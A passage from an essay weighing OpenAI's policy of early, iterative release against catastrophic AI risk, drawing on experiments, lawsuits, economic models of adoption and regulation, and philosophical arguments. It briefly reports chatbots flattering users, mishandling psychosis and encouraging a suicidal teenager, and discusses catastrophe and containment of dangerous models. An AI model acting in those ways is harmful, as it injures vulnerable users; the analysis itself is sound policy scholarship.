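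Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, made the same complaint about the letter. In the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she said that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks distracts from "the regulation and enforcement we need". Nature's editors made a similar argument that year in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* disputes.

The letter's organisers wanted developers to stop training larger models, while OpenAI wants to keep releasing them, so the complaint about the letter does not automatically apply to OpenAI. But Gebru and colleagues also rejected the idea, which OpenAI shares with the letter, that society must adapt to the technology. They saw the race to build larger systems as a set of choices driven by profit, and wanted regulation to shape those choices. On this view, the fifth step of OpenAI's argument means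 that the public must adjust to decisions it did not make.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harm. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

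The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

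The table compares people who read about existential threats with those who read nothing. A dash means the study reported no result for that question.

| Change in average rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (5-point scale) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (5-point scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (10-point scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
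| Impact of immediate harm (10-point scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After the researchers adjusted for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses, both increases in the first row remained statistically significant, as did the 0.18 in the second. The alarming headlines thus made people take existential risk more seriously without clearly reducing their concern about immediate harm. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

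One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger third study showed no such fall. Reading five headlines probably does not noticeably distract people, but the experiments cannot rule out a small effect, or a larger one from years of news coverage.

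Some campaigners have found that concern about present harm and concern about catastrophe can help each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI more. Someone who wants stricter rules against catastrophe may therefore be more persuasive if they talk about present harm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that people should generally presume that claims that one worry distracts from another are false.

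But public concern is a poor measure of what the critics fear most. A minister with limited time may have to choose between the two kinds of harm, even if voters worry about both. The experiments did not measure what lobbyists discuss with legislators, how regulators divide their staff or what companies spend on each kind of safety. A company could shift all of these without changing public opinion.

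The record of governments is mixed. At the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk concerned catastrophic dangers. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, also covered bias, fraud and privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported, partly because Gavin Newsom, California's governor, has dealt with present problems while scrutinizing proposals about future ones. California's legislature passed laws on catastrophic incidents and on companion chatbots in the same year.

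Some evidence about lobbying counts against this charge. Companies that wanted regulators to concentrate on catastrophe would probably welcome laws about it, but Alex Bores says OpenAI and others lobbied to weaken such a law in New York. OpenAI (2026) lists youth safety alongside the safety of frontier models in its public policy agenda, although the agenda does not show how hard the company pushes for each item. Companies may resist costly rules whether they address catastrophe or present harm.

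### Whether anything could count against early release

Altman's principles give critics a good example of unfalsifiability, because a harmless release and a harmful one could both end up as support for iterative deployment. GPT-2 did little harm, and Altman concluded that the worry about it had been misplaced, but he also credited that worry with leading OpenAI to the policy. About future mistakes, he wrote that the company "will learn quickly and course-correct".

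Good and bad launches cannot both be evidence that early release keeps harm tolerable. Suppose someone is 70% confident that it does, and expects 90% of launches to go well if they are right and 60% if they are wrong. One good launch should raise their confidence to about 78%, while one bad launch should lower it to about 37%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, if a good outcome would make someone more confident, a bad one has to make them less so.

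OpenAI can answer that it never promised launches without mistakes. It claims that mistakes will be small and that it will correct them, which is reasonable but could be proved wrong. Three things would count against OpenAI: a fault that an ordinary test could have found, a fault that the company knew about and left in place, or the same kind of failure recurring. By these standards, the sycophancy episode was partly a failure of the policy, because a simple test would have caught the problem. GPT-5's poor handling of psychosis three months later was further evidence against the policy.

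Breaking OpenAI's argument into steps therefore gives critics claims they could disprove. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefit and danger shifted, but it did not say how it would measure that shift. The danger is that, without a measure, the company can accept every criticism of a particular launch and still treat the general policy as settled.

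### What a company's motives can show

A policy can make money and still be right. Vaccines work even though drug companies profit from them. Even if OpenAI had adopted iterative deployment solely to sell subscriptions, public use might still reveal faults that tests miss.

Motives matter more when outsiders have to take the company's word. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman's stated goals also justify OpenAI's business decisions. He describes wide access as a way of spreading power, which lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as decentralising. That does not refute him, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from outside OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give vetted researchers access to privacy-protected records of use, with deeper access for auditors and legal protection for those who take part. Outsiders could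 then check the company's account of what it learns and whom its products hurt.

OpenAI can also point out that it published estimates of how many users show signs of distress. These gave critics some of their strongest evidence, and a company interested only in concealment would hardly have released them. But Steven Adler objected that a single set of figures cannot show whether people are getting safer.

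The charge also doesn't depend on thinking that future catastrophe is imaginary. Gebru and Bender dismiss "powerful digital minds", but MIRI's author believes AI could kill everyone and still rejects the idea that today's releases will teach companies how to prevent it. A person can fear both an engineered pandemic and a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager, and think that OpenAI is learning too little about either.

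### Telling an experiment from an excuse

Van de Poel's conditions help to decide whether an experiment on the public is acceptable. It is also worth asking whether a launch is an experiment at all. Five observable marks would help to distinguish a company that is trying to learn from one that calls the result learning afterwards:

- It states its questions before release. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses, so they could not quietly drop an awkward one. A company could likewise announce which harms it expects and how often.
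- It counts harms as well as uses, including harm to people who never used the product.
- It publishes the results on a fixed date, whether or not they are flattering.
- It sets a stopping rule, a result that will make it suspend the product. Large drug trials often have such rules and an independent committee to apply them.
- It arranges compensation for the injured in advance, so that they do not have to win a lawsuit first.

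OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and presented it as a safety measure. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes stronger built-in protections, features for healthy use and more controls for parents. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they say they are between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. Teenagers were already using ChatGPT, so holding the new version back might have left them with less protection. That makes the launch easier to justify than one that adds new dangers, but OpenAI still has to find out whether the protections work.

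The company stated worthwhile aims, such as helping teenagers to learn, think critically and use AI with confidence, but no questions with measurable answers. It might have made testable predictions, such as how often the new protections would miss a teenager in danger or how many children the age estimate would misclassify as adults.

OpenAI has begun to count its referrals to law enforcement. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The total could rise because more users are dangerous, because OpenAI has become better at finding them, or because it has lowered its threshold for calling the police. The total also doesn't measure how many people came to harm.

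OpenAI's news page listed a community safety report at the end of October, but the company will not publish the report until 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Seven weeks after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, called the product an unacceptable risk after extensive testing. It found failures in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

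OpenAI kept the service running. About three weeks after that verdict, it announced that ChatGPT would no longer give teenagers practical details about weapons, even if they showed no sign of violent intent. Rijo reports that ChatGPT can also end conversations fixated on violence. OpenAI continues to adjust the product, but it seems not to have said what result would make it suspend the service.

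Compensation is still up to the courts. OpenAI launched the teen version of ChatGPT while facing several lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths, as ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported.

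## Weighing present harm against future catastrophe

Accepting that OpenAI's products have injured people, and that the company has learned from some of those injuries, does not settle whether early release was worth it. That requires comparing harm that has already happened with a catastrophe that may never come. A small calculation with invented numbers shows where people disagree.

### A calculation with invented numbers

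Suppose a developer will one day build a system that may contain a catastrophic flaw. Five quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the system has such a flaw.
- *L* is the loss if nobody catches the flaw in time.
- *w* is the chance that the developer catches and corrects it without having released earlier systems to the public.
- *q* is the chance that the developer catches and corrects it after early releases.
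- *d* is the extra chance of a catastrophic flaw that early release adds by speeding up competition.

Without early release, the expected loss is *pL*(1 − *w*). With early release it is (*p* + *d*)*L*(1 − *q*). The difference between them is the amount of expected catastrophic loss that early release avoids:

*L*[*p*(*q* − *w*) − *d*(1 − *q*)]

The part with *q* − *w* is the value of what the developer learns, and the part with *d* is the harm from a faster race.

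If *L* is 1,000, *p* is 5%, *w* is 20%, *q* is 50% and *d* is 1%, early release reduces the expected loss from 40 to 30. It is then worthwhile if net present harm, which is the harm today's products do minus the good they do, is below 10 on the same scale. If the products do more good than harm, net present harm is negative, and a company could defend release without claiming to learn anything from it.

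Now suppose that lessons from weak systems hardly help with dangerous ones, so that *q* is only 22%. Early release then makes a catastrophe more likely and raises the expected loss from 40 to 46.8, even before counting injuries to users. With the other numbers unchanged, release reduces catastrophic risk only if *q* exceeds one third.

| Change to the original numbers | Expected catastrophic loss avoided |
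|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| *q* falls from 50% to 22% | −6.8 |
| *w* rises from 20% to 40% | 0 |
| *d* rises from 1% to 3% | 0 |
| *p* falls from 5% to 1% | −2 |
| *L* rises from 1,000 to 10,000 | 100 |

OpenAI's argument requires *q* to be well above *w* and *d* to be small. MIRI's author disputes that *q* is high, because he doubts that experience with today's systems will make lethal ones safe. METR's proposals for earlier testing and closer monitoring inside companies would raise *w*, so public release would add less. The AI Futures Project accepts that *d* is a serious drawback but still tentatively favours release. Matthew Raine's complaint is mainly about present harm, and he could make it even if OpenAI were right about everything else.

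Increasing *L*, the size of the catastrophe, scales the result but never changes its sign. Someone who thinks *L* is enormous because it includes human extinction can therefore ignore present harm only after showing that early release makes extinction less likely. If early release makes extinction more likely, an enormous *L* is an overwhelming reason against it.

In the original case, early release reduces catastrophic risk only if *p* is above about 1.7%, because a developer gains little from practising for a very unlikely danger. Someone who thinks catastrophe is improbable therefore has a weaker safety reason to release early, though they may have a good commercial one.

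The calculation leaves out the fifth step of OpenAI's argument. If early release gave society time to prepare, it would also reduce *L*. Reducing *L* by one tenth would lower the expected loss with release from 30 to 27 and raise the gain to 13.

### Learning by using AI

Economists have studied a similar choice in more detail, and they reach opposite conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people can discover harm only by using AI. In the model, a government chooses how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods. AI brings a known benefit, but it may also do damage that exceeds the benefit. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any damage, and if everyone uses it, they are certain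 to.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, the possible damage is 4, and the government counts the second period at 90% of the first. If the chance of damage is 30%, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, a loss of 0.2. But the government then learns whether AI is harmless and continues only if it is, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.63. The total is a gain of 0.43, compared with nothing if it never adopts AI, so it should accept the first-period loss in order to learn. In this example, learning raises the chance of damage below which the government should adopt AI from 25% to about 39%.

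Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which research reveals harm without anyone adopting the technology. With the same numbers, waiting one period for lab results is better than adopting at once if the lab would detect real harm more than about three times in four. This comparison also depends on *w* and *q*, and wide adoption loses its advantage as tests improve.

The result also depends on whether people can stop using AI once they have started. The table shows how learning affects first-period adoption. An optimist expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

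| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

If adoption is irreversible, optimists have a reason to adopt less at first, because they may later learn that the risk is higher than they thought. Pessimists, who would otherwise adopt nothing, have a reason to try some adoption. In the example, an optimist who puts the chance of damage at 20% would start with about 69% adoption instead of 100%, and a pessimist who puts it at 27% would start with about 45% instead of none.

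This supports OpenAI's argument where a fault is reversible and laboratories are bad at finding it. A hosted chatbot that people use in unexpected ways fits that description fairly well, but an engineered pandemic does not. Gans had in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he considers similar to those already known from earlier information technology. In his model, society survives the first period whatever happens, and even irreversible adoption means only that people must keep using a harmful technology.

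Gans also found that preparing for harm can reduce the need to learn from it. A government that invests in defences to limit the damage gains less from discovering it quickly, and has less reason to speed up a reversible adoption. In his expanded version of iterative deployment, Altman asks society both to build defences and to keep meeting new capabilities through use. Both may still be sensible, but better defences weaken the argument for learning through use.

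### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, makes the contrary assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes, however much or little they use the technology. In its model, a new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, and each sector of the economy can switch to the new one. A disaster may then occur, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back.

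While no disaster occurs, people grow more confident that none is coming. If μ is their current estimate of the chance of a disaster and λ is the rate at which a real one would reveal itself, the estimate changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and one that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the estimate to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to start in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and extend the technology to the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

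In this model, a technology that grows faster should spread more slowly if its possible damage exceeds what it produces. The damage rises with capability, so a faster-growing technology does more harm in the sectors that cannot abandon it. Its long-run benefits are also so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them. When the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

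Private companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm they cause. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A government that could not tax each sector according to its danger could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

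The 40 to 60 years are an illustration, and such a schedule is hard to imagine for a technology that hundreds of millions of people already use every week. The assumption about learning is also too simple, as the economists acknowledge. They say early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

Neither assumption fits every danger. People had to see AI in real use to learn how spies would disguise a cyberattack, but most of what OpenAI learned in 2026 about containing its most dangerous models came from inside the company. The evidence on catastrophic risk therefore fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption better than Gans's. But Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption needs an important correction, because people learn little about a model by waiting unless someone is studying it.

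### Testing and liability

In a 2025 interview, Altman accepted that AI posed serious risks in cybersecurity and biology, but said "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote this remark in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and study a way to learn without releasing a system to everyone.

Their model has a developer, a regulator and a population of possible users. The developer can release an algorithm to everybody or first test it on a limited group. A larger group is more likely to produce useful information, but each additional person adds less than the one before. The developer earns money from users and bears little of the harm to other people. The developer is also more optimistic than society about the risks.

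Economists often recommend making a company pay for the harm it causes. Liability does this after the harm occurs, and in the model it works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risks but fails if they disagree. Suppose a product is worth 50, and society sees a 10% chance that it will do 1,000 of damage. The expected damage is 100, so the product should stay off the market. A developer who honestly believes the chance is only 2% expects to pay 20, and so releases it.

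Liability also fails if the damage is more than the company could pay. A developer that shared society's 10% estimate but had only 400 to lose would expect to pay 40, and would again go ahead. This limit is decisive for a catastrophe, because no company can compensate the victims of a global pandemic, and no one could sue after human extinction.

A tax before release can prevent a release that the regulator already knows to be harmful. But to get a developer to run a trial of the right size, the regulator would have to base the tax on what the developer privately believes, and developers could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

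Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator decide in two stages. When the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the product to a test group smaller than the developer would choose. It then uses the results to approve wider release or order the product's withdrawal. This produces the best outcome in their model because a limit on the number of users works whether or not the developer is worried about the risks. If release is irreversible, a trial cannot help, and the regulator has to permit or forbid the product on existing evidence.

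In the earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found regulatory approval or mandatory testing insufficient, but their conclusion has since changed. This is a reason not to treat any one of these models as a policy prescription.

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider harm that users overlook when they decide whether to use a product, such as the slow loss of a skill. In the basic model, people pay less for an algorithm that they expect to hurt them, so the developer has some reason to be careful. If they don't notice the harm, they pay full price and the developer loses that reason. Flattery and emotional dependence may work this way, since people can enjoy both while being harmed.

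*Beware delaying public deployment* also objects to liability because a company that fears lawsuits may hold back its public products while still using more dangerous models internally, where they injure no customers. Liability could also cover harm that internal models do to outsiders, as in the Hugging Face attack, but only after someone traces the harm to the company.

### A limit on speed

In the newest of these models, people can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, both at MIT, assume that a firm can increase the scale of its technology but never reduce it. Scaling up is dangerous because it cannot be undone, while waiting leaves people without the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps more of the gains if things go well or suffers less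 of the harm if they go badly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, recommend that the regulator cap how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjust the cap as new information arrives. For example, a regulator might let a firm double the computing power used in its largest training run each year, and tighten or relax the limit after seeing the results.

The cap protects society even if the regulator does not know how the firm learns or how much it likes risk. If the firm goes as fast as the cap permits, society gets the path that the regulator would have chosen with its own information. If the firm goes more slowly, it has presumably learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and any reason strong enough to slow a firm that likes risk should also be strong enough for society. The regulator therefore gets some benefit from the firm's private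 knowledge without having to extract it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules that protect society in this way, only the cap leaves the regulator with no reason to abandon it later.

Iterative deployment and a speed limit both involve small steps with time to learn between them, but under iterative deployment OpenAI decides how large its own steps are. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap can also apply to development, so a company could not comply by releasing weak models to the public while quickly developing stronger ones in private. That answers the AI Futures Project's complaint about delays that affect only the public.

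Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it, and leave these questions to democratic debate. They also do not support every call for caution. In retrospect, they consider the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in the June 2026 version of the paper, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The Raine family would also dispute the claim that there had been no significant harm, although the letter concerned larger dangers than those of a chatbot.

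### Whether safety measures postpone failure until it is worse

The economic models treat time as useful, but the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2025) that extra time before a failure can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Refusing would be kinder, because she might break an ankle if she fell now but would die if she fell from higher up.

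Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The conclusion is that people should not adopt the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle because anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. They suggest that a "failure" could mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the injuries in the lawsuits against OpenAI would not count as the first failure.

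They examine three kinds of reply. An optimist denies that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. Someone who favours mitigation accepts that AI will fail but expects to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Someone who takes the view they call holism accepts that safety measures may make the first failure worse, but looks at the whole series of events. For example, a serious first accident might teach people more than a mild one, or AI might do enough good beforehand to outweigh the harm.

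Cappelen and colleagues think all three replies face the same difficulties. Safety depends on fallible people, rules and machines, which limits how reliable it can become. It also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. And even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety by chance, with worse results the later it happened. They answer those who hope to learn from a bad fall by arguing that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who believes a severe first accident would make people give up climbing for good.

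The argument is weakest where it treats failure as certain. If the damage from a failure doubles with each generation of AI, a safety measure that delays the first failure by two generations makes the damage four times as great. But the measure would still reduce expected harm if the extra time gave people a better than three-in-four chance of preventing the failure altogether. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such a high chance is realistic, but their doubts about perfect safety do not prove that failure is certain. They also mention a reply from people who think nobody can assign sensible probabilities to these events, but they leave that reply for later work.

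Many safety measures are also less like chalk than like handles fixed to the rock, an example from Cappelen and colleagues. Handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. The ability to stop a model within seconds works like these handles. A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *AI Safety*, pointed out that the main measure people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky want is a halt to AI development. In the climbing analogy, a halt would mean asking the climber to come down.

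The argument works better against measures that mainly help a company sell its product and build the next one. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT less likely to flatter people, users are safer, but the company also keeps its customers and investors, which could contribute to *d*. Even so, it would be perverse to leave the fault in place for that reason, because flattery harms people now and is very unlikely to cause the kind of alarm that would stop AI development.

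Some people hope that a limited AI disaster would serve as a warning. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein suggest that people who think a ban is humanity's best chance should be ready to use AI accidents to win one. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an early disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and so might not lead anyone to act against superintelligence. For instance, people could respond to an AI-assisted bioweapon by regulating laboratories. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says it is quite plausible that no such event will produce an adequate response.

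*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* raises a moral objection, calling it callous to hope for a disaster that makes campaigning easier. It adds that people learn from a disaster only if they already understand what it means. A defender of early release can accept the moral objection, because hoping to find faults while they are small is different from hoping that somebody gets hurt. That difference disappears if a company knows about a harmful fault and leaves it in place to see what happens.

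### What expected value leaves out

The opening calculation measured every kind of harm on one scale and added up the total. Suppose early release would kill 100 people but reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 8,000 lives on average, so early release would have a much higher expected value.

Some moral philosophers reject this kind of addition and instead compare the strongest complaint that any one person could make under each option. A person who dies because of a chatbot has a very strong complaint, while each of the eight billion has lost only a one-in-a-million chance of survival. On this view, small complaints do not add up to a large one, however many there are.

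The reply is that nobody knows in advance who the 100 will be. Before release, each of several hundred million users also faces only a tiny risk, so the comparison is between two tiny risks. This is fair if the risk is spread evenly. It is weaker for chatbots, because a company can predict that people in crisis, people prone to delusions, and children are in most danger, even if it does not know their names. If the catastrophe did happen, everyone would have the strongest possible complaint at once.

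Adding up harms and benefits also ignores that they may fall on different people. A patient can accept a medicine's side effects because they hope to get well themselves. With early release, some people are harmed and others may benefit years later. Guerreiro and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that a government can move money from those who gain to those who lose. In principle, it could do much of this. One dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would pay a thousand injured people or families $900,000 each. But nobody has set up such a fund, and money cannot compensate people who have died.

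Consent would make the unequal burden easier to defend, but most users and bystanders have not given it. The same objection applies to the risk of catastrophe, because nobody asked the world's eight billion people whether companies should build systems that might kill them.

That affects how much harm a developer can excuse. A doctor who tests a vaccine on volunteers did not create the disease, but an AI developer that harms people to learn how to prevent a catastrophe is helping to create the danger, and it could also reduce that danger by building less. OpenAI can answer that other companies would build the systems anyway. That may be true, but OpenAI would still have to show that its own releases don't speed up the race, so the argument again depends on *d*.

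### Not knowing the probability of catastrophe

Nobody can estimate *p* from past cases, as an insurer can with car accidents. *AI Survival Stories* offers one way to estimate it. Humanity survives if any of four things happens: science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, people ban it, its goals lead it to leave humanity alone, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The estimate of doom is the product of the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

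| Chance that each of the four fails | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |

Reasonable people could defend different figures in the left-hand column, and small differences there produce huge ones on the right. The starting assumption may also matter. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, notes that most debates start by assuming that humanity survives and then look for ways it might die. *AI Survival Stories* instead assumes destruction and looks for ways to avoid it, which puts the burden of proof on people who are not worried.

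Precaution, a common response to this much uncertainty, does not clearly favour either side, since release might speed up the race and secrecy might leave everyone unprepared. It is more useful for identifying which mistakes to avoid, namely those that cannot be reversed. A company can release a withheld model next month, but it cannot retrieve published weights or bring back someone who has died. This favours limited trials and adjustable limits, even if people disagree about *p*.

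### Whether the choice is forced

The calculation compared early release with no early release, but developers can also release a system in stages. The next table keeps the original values of *L*, *p* and *w*, and adds invented figures for net present harm and for a staged release.

| Option | *q* | *d* | Catastrophic loss avoided | Net present harm | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early release | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
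| Early release to everyone | 50% | 1% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Early release in stages | 45% | 0.5% | 9.75 | 2 | 7.75 |

Early release to everyone does more good than harm, but it is still the wrong choice here because staged release gives nearly the same protection against catastrophe with a third of the present harm. To defend early release, a developer therefore has to show both that it is better than doing nothing and that the developer could not have learned nearly as much with less harm to users. What the developer learns does not justify injuries that an ordinary test would have prevented, because it could have learned the same things without them.

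*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between kinds of harm. Several measures that OpenAI adopted late would probably reduce both present harm and the risk of catastrophe. For example, searching whole conversations for danger that builds up slowly can help a person in crisis and reveal someone who is building a weapon by asking a series of questions that each look harmless.

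Some trade-offs would remain. Closer monitoring intrudes on people who confide in a chatbot, and a developer cannot use the same staff and computing power to test for suicide risk and biological weapons at the same time. A slower release also keeps a model from people it would help. These conflicts are narrower than a choice between today's users and the survival of humanity, and a developer can measure much of what it gives up in each one.
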